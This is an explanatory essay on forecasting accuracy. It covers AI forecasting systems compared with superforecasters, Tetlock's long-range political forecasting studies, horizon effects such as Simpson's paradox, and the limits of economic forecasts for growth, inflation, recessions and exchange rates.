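So far the gains from averaging AI runs have been modest. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging the forecasts from ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the score from 0.152, the average for a single run, to 0.142. The paper's own method did better than averaging. It makes the answers to related questions logically consistent, so that a coup by June, for example, can't get a higher chance than a coup by December. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged the forecasts of four different models and got 0.219, no better than the best model's 0.217.

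Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from run to run. If half of the noise is common to all runs, ten runs still leave 55% of it and a million runs leave 50%. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all runs make in the same direction. *AIA Forecaster* reports that language models hedge, so an event with a true chance of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. It corrects for this statistically by pushing forecasts away from 50%. Averaging did help with other faults, such as a run that missed a key fact or used the wrong base rate. But when the developers asked a language model to weigh the forecasts and pick a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the plain average. A supervising agent that looked up the points in dispute worked better.

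Training can improve a model's forecasts more than averaging several runs does. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested an open model on 965 questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead. Taking the median of five runs improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179. Training it on past questions, with the Brier score as the reward, improved a single run to 0.166, and the median of five trained runs scored 0.161. Using the same three-part model, the team, which again includes Satopää and Tetlock, attributed most of the gain from training to less bias and more information, and very little to less noise.

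The trained and untrained versions had read the same news summaries, so the extra information in the trained version's forecasts came from making better use of them. These questions were therefore partly computation-limited for the untrained model. No people took part in the experiment, so it does not show whether the same is true for a superforecaster.

### Evidence that nobody has read

If superforecasters have already removed most of the noise from their forecasts, a machine would have to know things they don't to do much better. The argument that it could is that most public evidence about most questions goes unread, because reading it takes too long or requires an uncommon language.

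In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people compete with AI systems, an agent built by the company Preseen answered one question by interpreting election results that Ethiopia's election board had published as PDFs in Amharic. For another, about the Pope's travel schedule, it monitored Vatican newsletters. An agent can do research in half an hour that would take an experienced forecaster about a week. It also has less need for the shortcuts people take, such as making one overall guess about a plan with many steps, because it can look up how often each step has succeeded.

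Alexander tried this in July 2026 for Astral Codex Ten. He asked a system from another company, FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasoning covered the biology, the timetable of a new project to end such infections, the public's willingness to use the results, and the difficulty of measuring success. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The outcome won't be known until 2040, but in this case FutureSearch's estimate was about the same as the human's.

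Machines can also practise on past events. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 7,076 questions, giving it only news from before a cutoff date. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and the training reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored better than the average of the eight. People cannot practise like this on events they remember. They also get far fewer questions. The largest comparison in the Good Judgment study covered 191, drawn from four years of forecasting. The method depends on keeping later news away from the model, which *AIA Forecaster* reports was surprisingly hard.

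One way to test whether this reading turns up anything new is to combine an AI's forecasts with a market price. If the combination is more accurate than the price alone, the AI has contributed something that traders missed. *AIA Forecaster* passed this test on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, although on its own it was less accurate than the market. The models in *ForecastGym* failed it, because giving them a weight of 20% and the market 80% produced a worse score (0.179) than the market alone (0.176). The two results do not contradict each other, since the systems and questions were different, but they show that unread evidence does not always help much.

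The information also has to exist. An agent could read every Vatican newsletter and still not learn about a trip that the Pope has yet to decide on. The Amharic documents helped because the votes had already been cast. The argument is therefore strongest when public records already contain signs of the answer, and weaker when the answer depends on a choice nobody has made.

### Alexander's estimates

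In Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Alexander tried to quantify how far such advantages might take an AI, using a scale based on Metaculus results. Answering 50% to every question scores about −20, and an average person scores 0. The best specialised AI scores about 30, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight roughly 100. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, scores 50 by its own account, though a reviewer of the essay thought 40 was more realistic.

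Alexander's first comparison uses the study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in which markets had 3% to 6% less error than simple models. If the best AI beats the best people by a similar margin, he calculates, it will reach 56. He does not show the arithmetic, but one can reproduce it by starting from Samotsvety at 50 and treating the scale as linear in Brier score. Cutting root-mean-square error by 6% cuts the Brier score by about 12%, and 12% of the 50 points remaining above Samotsvety is 6. A human team therefore claims to have already covered 15 of the 21 points between the professionals and 56. If Samotsvety is placed at 40 instead, the same calculation puts the AI at 47.

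The second comparison assumes that AI will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the professionals, which gives 50 + 15 = 65. If the reviewer is right about Samotsvety, the same calculation gives 40 + 5 = 45. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a track record that Alexander himself calls something of an advertisement.

His third comparison is with chess. The best programs can now give a top human a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three, or roughly three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He estimates that three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals would put the best AI at around 85. But chess involves no chance or hidden information, so a grandmaster loses points to a perfect player only through bad calculation, whereas a forecaster also loses points to chance.

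All three are analogies with the size of some earlier advance, and none measures irreducible error. The professionals' 35 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.12. On the same straight-line conversion, an irreducible error of 0.10 on these questions would limit every forecaster to about 46, making both 56 and 65 impossible. If it were 0.03, the limit would be about 84. The analogies with films, star forecasters and chess don't help to choose between those two limits. Alexander calls the exercise napkin maths done partly with AI help, and allows that the true gain could be some totally different amount.

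### What a small gain is worth

Alexander also translates his scores into probabilities. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, an AI with a score of 56 would, on average, give it 54%. An AI with a score of 65 would give it 56%, and one with a score of 85 would give it 62%.

An AI that is four points better than the market on average could be disagreeing with it by 14 points on every question. Suppose the market's forecast is 50% on many questions, and a well-calibrated AI forecasts 64% on half of them and 36% on the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, compared with the market's 50%.

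This adds up for a company that makes many decisions. Suppose it considers 200 projects a year, each of which will gain or lose a million dollars and seems equally likely to do either. Without a better forecast, it can expect to break even. If the AI sorts the projects into a hundred with a 64% chance of success and a hundred with a 36% chance, and the company takes on only the better group, it can expect 64 successes and 36 failures, for a profit of $28 million. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of an overall loss is well under 1%. A company deciding on a single project from the better group would still have a 36% chance of losing a million dollars. Goel and his co-authors had rare decisions like this in mind when they played down small gains in accuracy.

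The gain shrinks if the projects share a risk. When all of them depend on the same interest rate, one mistake about that rate can ruin the whole year's results. A better forecast is also useful only if it changes what people do. An embassy that will evacuate its staff at any risk of war above 5% gains nothing from learning that the risk is 64% rather than 50%.

Low cost may matter more than extra accuracy. Alexander notes that institutions consult human superforecasters only on a few very important questions, because it takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Most decisions get no formal forecast, so the fair alternative to compare an AI with is somebody's unaided guess. In the Good Judgment data, change happened on about a fifth of the questions, so anyone who answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16. The untrained volunteers did worse, scoring 0.19. An AI that only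 matched existing superforecasters, at $8 a question, would be a large improvement on unaided guesses. Alexander suspects that even the gains he hopes for from better AI are small compared with what institutions could gain by listening to forecasters at all.

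## How quickly geopolitical forecasts lose accuracy

How long political forecasts stay better than chance depends on the forecaster and the question. Popular accounts often give a general limit of about one year, or about five. Both figures resemble findings from Philip Tetlock's research, but each finding covers only some forecasters and some questions.

### Expert Political Judgment

The five-year figure comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book in which Tetlock analysed forecasts he had collected from specialists in the late twentieth century. Each specialist answered questions about two countries inside their field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with educated outsiders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting, gives examples of typical questions. Specialists had to predict whether the majority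 party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later, or whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The easiest baseline to beat was the "dart-throwing chimp", which picks among three answers at random and is right a third of the time. A harder one was to forecast each outcome at its base rate.

Some of the questions were about events 10 or 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year outcomes were known, and none of the 25-year ones. The book therefore compares forecasts one to two years ahead with forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. That comparison can't show how accuracy changes during the first year, or whether forecasts have any accuracy left after ten years.

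Tetlock later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Readers can easily misremember this as a claim that accuracy reached chance. Open Philanthropy's reviewer checked the scores in the earlier book and found a smaller gap between short-range and long-range forecasts than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but they did better than random guessing. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended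 on the region, the period and the kind of outcome. The book had no evidence on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond three to five years.

### The Good Judgment Project

Better evidence about the first year comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US government forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly with forecasts one to six months ahead. Moore, Swift and colleagues published a list of the questions with their 2017 paper *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The first, from September 1, 2011, was whether the six-party talks with North Korea would formally resume that year, so even the earliest forecasts on it looked only four months ahead.

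At this range, ordinary forecasters did much better than chance. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a result in which forecasters' estimates were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for chance.

Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished final report that tracks accuracy over a longer period before questions closed. The chart measures discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Just before questions closed, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were both almost perfect. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were still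 well above it and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

The claim that forecasts reach chance after a year is roughly true of ordinary volunteers in this tournament but false of the best forecasters. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, also give a reason to think the superforecasters' lead was not luck. People who come top by luck usually fall back the next year, but the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

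According to an often-repeated comparison, which AI Impacts quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. AI Impacts cautions that this may not hold for other kinds of question.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) compared superforecasters with users of the public site GJ Open and found that the superforecasters had significantly less error at every lead time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding agrees with the tournament results. A forecaster can be more accurate at every lead time without losing accuracy more slowly, like the insider in the imaginary two-state country.

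### Forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few forecasters what would happen over the next 25 years, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one nuclear test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders or countries would change through secession, war or negotiation.

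He chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and tried to avoid questions that were impossibly hard or too easy. For example, he did not ask who would be president of the United States in 25 years, which would be too hard, or whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, which would be too easy. People counted as specialists if they had worked or written on the subject. There were 4 specialists on nuclear weapons in the first group and 11 in the second, and 9 on borders. Everyone else was a well-educated generalist. All of them spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.

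The table compares their Brier scores with the score for always forecasting the base rate, here the share of cases in which change happened. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so it is a demanding baseline.

| | Cases with a change | Always forecasting the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
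| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Error rises partly because a country has more chances to change in 25 years than in 5, which makes outcomes less one-sided and harder to forecast. In the base-rate column, this effect raises the error by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years for both subjects. The specialists' error rose by only 0.03 on nuclear weapons but by 0.09 on borders. Even at 25 years, their error on nuclear weapons was half that of the base rate. Their error on borders was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

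Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists did. On average, specialists gave the countries that went nuclear a 72% chance of doing so within 25 years and gave those that did not a 9% chance, while generalists gave them 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. In forecasts about borders, the two groups' error rates were nearly the same.

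The specialists seem to have understood what separates countries that could build a bomb from countries that will. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build nuclear weapons but that powerful forces deterred them. The same specialist worried about South Asia, where India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring", and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues picked this example knowing the outcome, but they report that other specialists' forecasts followed the same pattern.

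### Handling long periods

Some of the error at long range came from handling time badly. If an event has a chance f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A constant 1% yearly risk compounds to 63% over a century. Someone who gives a country a 20% chance of going nuclear within 5 years should likewise say 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25, unless there is a reason to expect the risk to change. Forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but most who started at 10% or more did not raise them enough. Specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the compounded figures. A forecaster could correct this error without learning anything new about the country, so the questions were partly computation-limited.

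Averaging forecasts also helped most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, the most accurate way to combine forecasts was a method designed to pool what different people know. At 25 years, simple averaging, which mainly removes noise, was slightly more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that individual forecasters had special knowledge worth pooling over the shorter periods, and that over 25 years they may have disagreed mostly because of noise.

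### How much the 25-year study can show

All the successes in forecasting nuclear weapons involve India, Pakistan or North Korea. These countries account for five of the 42 answers at 25 years, because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. At 5 years, the only event was Pakistan's tests in 1998. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to critics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that an official who acted whenever the specialists' 5-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. With one event and eleven specialists, 82% must mean that nine of the eleven gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

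The 25-year forecasts were also rarely tested on events 25 years away. Forecasters predicted whether something would happen at any time within the period, so Pakistan's nuclear tests counted as a success for a forecast made only a year earlier. The other four successes came about 9, 10, 10 and 18 years after the forecast. For countries that never went nuclear, such as Sweden and Brazil, the forecasts did have to hold for the whole period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that specialists can tell which countries will stay as they are for 25 years than that they can foresee a change 25 years away.

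Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the three horizons and extended it to a century. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no more accurate than always assigning a 50% probability just after 50 years, while specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons are still clearly more accurate than that after 100. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because 50% is a very poor forecast for something that happens to 12% of countries in 25 years.

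In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance that someone would use one in combat within ten years at 5%, and generalists put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, against 0.73 for the generalists. Because history happened only once, the record can't show whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

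### The critics and the reply

Three political scientists published comments on the study. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast agreed that the forecasters had done well but thought expertise looked overrated, since it made no difference to forecasts about borders. He suggested specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is technical, and newspaper readers overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. A border dispute takes less technical knowledge to follow.

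Daniel Treisman's explanation was that expertise helps when causes are fairly regular but not too obvious. Generalists also get the answer right when causes are very regular, and nobody does when they are irregular. Specialists can check whether a country meets the requirements for building a nuclear bomb, such as having the technology and leaders who want one, but borders change in too many ways for any list to cover. Treisman also pointed out that longer-range forecasts are not always harder. For example, he said the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run.

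In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues accepted this and added results that fit it. Specialists' AUC for nuclear weapons fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Tetlock and colleagues thought scores this high probably meant that most of the questions were easy compared with those in other tournaments and that the forecasters were unusually good.

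Etel Solingen proposed that generalists had gone wrong by relying on a popular theory of international relations, in which a state with nuclear-armed enemies and enough money to build a bomb will eventually build one. Tetlock and colleagues checked this against eight countries that were likely to go nuclear according to the theory but never did. Generalists gave higher probabilities of going nuclear than specialists did for six of them, including Taiwan (7% versus 1%) and Iraq (49% versus 37%). The exceptions were Germany, to which both groups gave about 5%, and Iran, to which generalists gave 46% and specialists 52%.

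Iran is the specialists' most obvious miss, although Tetlock and colleagues regard it as a close call. They warn in the reply that the specialists' advantage would have quickly disappeared if a nuclear Iran had set off a chain reaction in the region. Their own earlier calculation suggests that most of the advantage would have remained. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all gone nuclear, everyone's error rose sharply, but the specialists' advantage over generalists shrank only from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

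Specialists still won when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that went nuclear, so the specialists' success was not due only to dismissing easy cases such as Sweden. That test alone is weak evidence, because anyone who exaggerates every risk will do well on countries where the risk came true. But specialists also won when the test included Iran, and again when it included Iraq, Syria and Libya, so exaggeration is an unlikely explanation.

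Poast's more basic objection was that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong thing to score, because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990, for example, John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to war and instability, but only if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but it was never tested, because its condition never occurred. The reply does concede that a government that hears Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear will want to know how sanctions or threats would change that number.

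### Why long-range forecasts can look more accurate

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions on any subject and anyone can judge the outcome. In this dataset, the largest collection of long-range forecasts, predictions that looked further ahead were more accurate, which appears to contradict the earlier findings.

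| Time ahead | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The mix of forecasters doesn't explain this, because active and occasional users made up similar shares of each group. The most likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a forecaster answers two kinds of question. Her Brier score on close elections is 0.15 a month ahead and 0.24 a year ahead. Her score on whether borders will move is 0.02 a month ahead and 0.04 a year ahead. She is less accurate a year ahead on both. But if 80% of her one-month forecasts are about elections and 80% of her one-year forecasts are about borders, her average score improves from 0.124 at one month to 0.080 at one year. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

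Differences between questions can also make accuracy seem to decline faster than it does. If a tournament's short-range questions are mostly easy ones about whether a government will survive the month, and its long-range questions are harder ones about elections, accuracy will seem to fall sharply as the time range grows, even if it barely changes on any one question. Comparing separate sets of questions therefore can't show how fast forecasts lose accuracy.

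Rethink Priorities also looked at 798 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, using the crowd's forecasts for the same question at different stages. This reduces the problem of comparing different questions, although not every question appears at every stage. The error rose only from 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.169 for the most distant group.

The obvious remedy is to follow the same questions over time, but this needs care when questions can close early. For example, a hundred questions might open on January 1, each asking whether a particular leader will fall by the end of the year. If a leader falls in March, the question closes then, so it has no forecast from 300 days before closing. Only questions still open in late October have such a forecast, and in nearly all of those the leader survives the year. A chart that counts back from the closing date would therefore compare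 very different sets of leaders at 30 days and at 300. The Good Judgment chart counts back in this way, and few of the project's questions stayed open for a year, so its results at 375 days are less certain than those at 125.

The 25-year study avoids that problem by covering the same countries at all three horizons, but it changes the length of the period. A border that moves within 25 years may not have moved within 5, so the forecasts at each horizon are about different events. In a cleaner test, forecasters would predict who will govern each of a hundred countries on a fixed date. They would do this two years, one year, six months and one month before that date, and researchers would score the forecasts for all hundred countries each time. Where that is impossible, researchers can adjust for timing statistically, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* does when it measures the skill of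 tournament forecasters.

Old forecasts also provide little evidence about long-range accuracy. Open Philanthropy searched for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and commissioned a study of them, but advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but hardly any included a probability, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. The study also treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to odd judgments of other kinds of forecasts.

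On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap was wider for forecasts that looked further ahead. For PredictionBook forecasts more than a year ahead, the best simple correction was to shrink each probability slightly and then subtract about ten percentage points. Rethink Priorities advises treating these numbers with caution, and the correction would not suit every subject. In the 25-year study, forecasts about borders were already one to three points too low on average, so subtracting ten more would have made them worse.

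### Which political questions stay predictable

How far ahead a forecast stays useful depends first on how often its subject changes. In the imaginary two-state country, where power has a 5% chance of changing hands each month, the best attainable Brier score rises to 0.179 for forecasts six months ahead. If the chance were 1% a year, close to the rate at which the borders in Tetlock's study changed, the score would take about 31 years to get that high. A forecaster with very little skill can therefore be right about a slow-changing subject for decades by predicting no change.

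Forecasters show skill by identifying the exceptions, which is easiest when a change requires long and visible preparation. Tetlock and colleagues think that the answers to a few questions might capture most of what the specialists on nuclear weapons knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is in danger, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, attacks or aid could make it stop. These answers often stay the same for years, so a forecast based on them can too.

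Of these forecasts, those about elections and changes of leader lose accuracy fastest. Power changes hands often in established democracies, and the result can depend on a few points of support that nobody can measure years in advance. Open Philanthropy's reviewer writes that probably nobody can predict better than chance which party will have a majority two elections from now. Forecasts about borders fall in between. Forecasters could identify which borders were at risk up to about ten years ahead, but by 25 years they had lost most of their advantage over the base rate.

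Forecasters can also identify a risk more easily than they can say when or how it will come true. An engineer can tell from the slope and soil that a house will probably slide down its hill one day, without knowing which storm will move it. Surprise attacks are an extreme case because the attacker tries to hide the date. Poast's example of a good long-range forecast is *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, in which John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles would bring great danger to Europe. Tetlock and colleagues reply that even the shrewdest reader of the treaty could not have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the attempts by Britain and France to appease it.

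## How far ahead the economy can be forecast

Statistics on growth and prices come out every month or quarter, so researchers can measure how fast forecasts lose accuracy much more precisely for the economy than for politics. They usually compare a forecast with the variable's long-run average, which serves the same purpose as the base rate for yes-or-no questions.

### The content horizon

The economist John Galbraith, in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, introduced the term "content horizon" for the furthest lead time at which a forecast still has a smaller squared error than the long-run average. The forecast content at horizon s is

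C(s) = 1 − MSE_forecast(s) / MSE_average(s),

where MSE is the mean squared error. Content is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the average, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose growth averages 0.5% a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and 40% of any departure from the average carries over into the next quarter. If growth is 1.1% this quarter, the best forecast is 0.74% for the next quarter, 0.60% for the one after and 0.54% for the third. The content of a forecast is the proportion by which it reduces the expected squared error, compared with always forecasting the average. Here it is 0.4^(2s) for a forecast s quarters ahead, which is 16% for one quarter, under 3% for two and 0.4% for three. If 90% of each departure carried over, content would still be 43% after four quarters and 19% after eight.

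In theory, content in this example never quite reaches zero. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the average and the 40% from past data, and mistakes in those estimates soon cost more than 0.4%. Researchers therefore often report the horizon at which content drops below a small threshold, such as 5%. (For series like this one, Catt's measure of forecastability is simply −½ log(1 − C), so the two measures agree about which horizons are worth forecasting.)

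### Output growth and inflation

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) estimated content horizons for the United States and Canada in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, using data from 1969 to early 2004. They tried models that use only a variable's own past, models that condense up to 229 other series into a few common factors, and averages of the two. The table gives the furthest horizon at which the best method's content was at least 5%. The longest horizons they examined were 36 months for monthly data and 16 quarters for quarterly data.

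| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, quarterly | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| Industrial production growth, monthly | 1 month | not tested |
| Inflation over 12 months | 36 months or more | 36 months or more |
| Trade balance, share of GDP | 16 quarters or more | 16 quarters or more |
| Government surplus or deficit, share of GDP | 16 quarters or more | 7 quarters |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. For growth in Canadian disposable income, a theoretical formula gave a horizon of 3 quarters and the forecasting exercise gave 16 or more. But under every method, output growth was very hard to predict beyond the next quarter.

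Galbraith and Tkacz warn that the result for inflation may overstate how predictable it is. Suppose inflation hovers around 8% for ten years and then around 2% for twenty. Its average is 4%, which is a bad forecast in almost every year. Repeating last year's figure would be much more accurate, even if the movements around 8% and 2% are completely unpredictable.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, studied a later period, from 1996 to 2016, when inflation in rich countries was much steadier. They used the average forecast from Consensus Economics' survey of professional forecasters rather than building models. The forecasts covered the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead. They tested whether the squared error was smaller than the variance of the outcomes, and whether forecasts and outcomes rose and fell together. A forecaster who was always two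 points too high but got every turn right would fail the first test and pass the second.

For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across countries was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For inflation it was 3 quarters on both, but this is less impressive than it seems because the survey asks about inflation over a year. A forecast for three quarters ahead therefore covers the current quarter and the three after it. Forecasters already have some price data for the current quarter, so they could beat the long-run average just by using those data and assuming average inflation for the other three quarters. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts for American inflation did settle at about 2.3%, close to the 2.27% average for the period.

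The same overlap explains why economists disagree about how far ahead they can forecast growth. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier findings of about one quarter for growth since the previous quarter, about four quarters for growth since the same quarter a year earlier, and up to six quarters for annual growth. These limits can all be right because the growth measures with longer limits include months that have already happened.

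Measuring a short limit also does not prove that the economy is unpredictable beyond it. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series that was predictable in principle at every horizon, though only weakly at long ones. Their tests detected predictability four or more periods ahead in just 1% to 3% of runs. They also note that the limit applies only to the forecasts tested, and that someone using better information might forecast further ahead.

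Economists routinely publish forecasts beyond these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz collected about eighty published studies, and those that forecast American GDP had a median horizon of eight quarters. Meteorologists, by contrast, usually issue daily temperature forecasts for no more than seven days ahead. If they had to forecast the temperature a year from today, they would quote the historical average for that date.

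### Recessions

A forecaster can have a good average record and still miss every recession, which is when governments and companies most need warning. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 cases (12%). They counted a recession as predicted if the forecast was for negative growth. The private forecasts are again the averages from Consensus Economics, and the official ones are from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

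| Date of forecast | Private: recessions foreseen | Private: false alarms | IMF: recessions foreseen | IMF: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%. At that point, private forecasters predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions across 63 countries, and they were still missing 35 in October of the recession year. The IMF did about as badly, and its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the private forecasters' errors. Over all years, private forecasts made in October of the year before were more accurate than the IMF's for 47 of the 63 countries, although the difference was statistically significant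 for only 14. The IMF's forecasts were significantly more accurate for 3.

Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, during the global financial crisis, so failing to foresee that one crisis meant missing more than a quarter of the total. The record before 2008 was even worse. In their April forecasts for the following year, neither private forecasters nor the IMF predicted any of the 70 earlier recessions.

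One possible defence is that these are forecasts of average growth, which can be positive even when the forecaster sees a high risk of recession. Suppose growth would be −2% in a recession and 3% in any other year. A forecaster who puts the chance of recession at 30%, far above the usual 12%, should still forecast growth of 1.5%. The forecast turns negative only when the chance of recession exceeds 60%. Counting negative forecasts therefore understates what economists know about risk.

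Forecasters who saw an unusually high risk of recession would have predicted lower growth than usual, even if they did not predict a recession. An and colleagues found that early in the year before a recession, forecasts of growth in the recession year were very close to the average for all years, and that they began to fall below it only around mid-year. Forecasters therefore seem to get some warning about six months before a recession year begins, but hardly any earlier.

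Some of the remaining error was avoidable, because forecasters were slow to use news. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to cut it by another third of a point by the following October. If they had used the news fully, the first cut would not have predicted the second. A reader could have improved the forecast by extending the cut, without any new information. An and colleagues found no significant sign of this sluggishness in recession years, when forecasters revised much faster.

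Forecasters may miss recessions because they lack information, have more to lose from a false alarm than to gain from a correct warning, or are slow to give up their earlier views. Fear of a false alarm can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters missed booms as well. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. Sudden financial crises don't fully explain the misses either, because leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference.

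### Exchange rates

Exchange rates have no stable long-run average to return to, so economists compare forecasts with a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that explained exchange rates by differences in money supply, output, inflation and interest rates. According to *EXFormer* (2025), the random walk consistently beat these models in forecasting major currencies up to a year ahead.

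Later economists claimed to have solved this puzzle, and their claims hold up in some cases. Rossi (2013) reviewed their work in *Exchange Rate Predictability* and found that models do best when they are linear, have few parameters to estimate, and use one of two kinds of predictor. One is a country's net foreign assets (what it owns abroad minus what it owes). The other comes from the Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output. But VoxEU's *Are exchange rates predictable?*, Rossi's summary of the review, reports that every model worked better in some periods than in others. It found no pattern in which horizons or periods suited which model, so a forecaster could not have known in advance when to trust one.

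More flexible methods have done little better. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) tested four machine-learning methods, each combining many decision trees, on the exchange rate between the Canadian and American dollars. None beat the random walk, which predicts no change. The models relied mostly on the last few values of the exchange rate, so they had more or less learned to make the same prediction.

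Efficient market theory may explain why it is so hard to predict whether an exchange rate will rise or fall, but it does not rule out forecasting how much the rate will move. According to Galbraith and Tkacz, the content horizon is close to zero for changes in exchange rates but substantial for their variance. A company with foreign customers may be able to predict and plan for a turbulent few months without knowing which way its currency will move.

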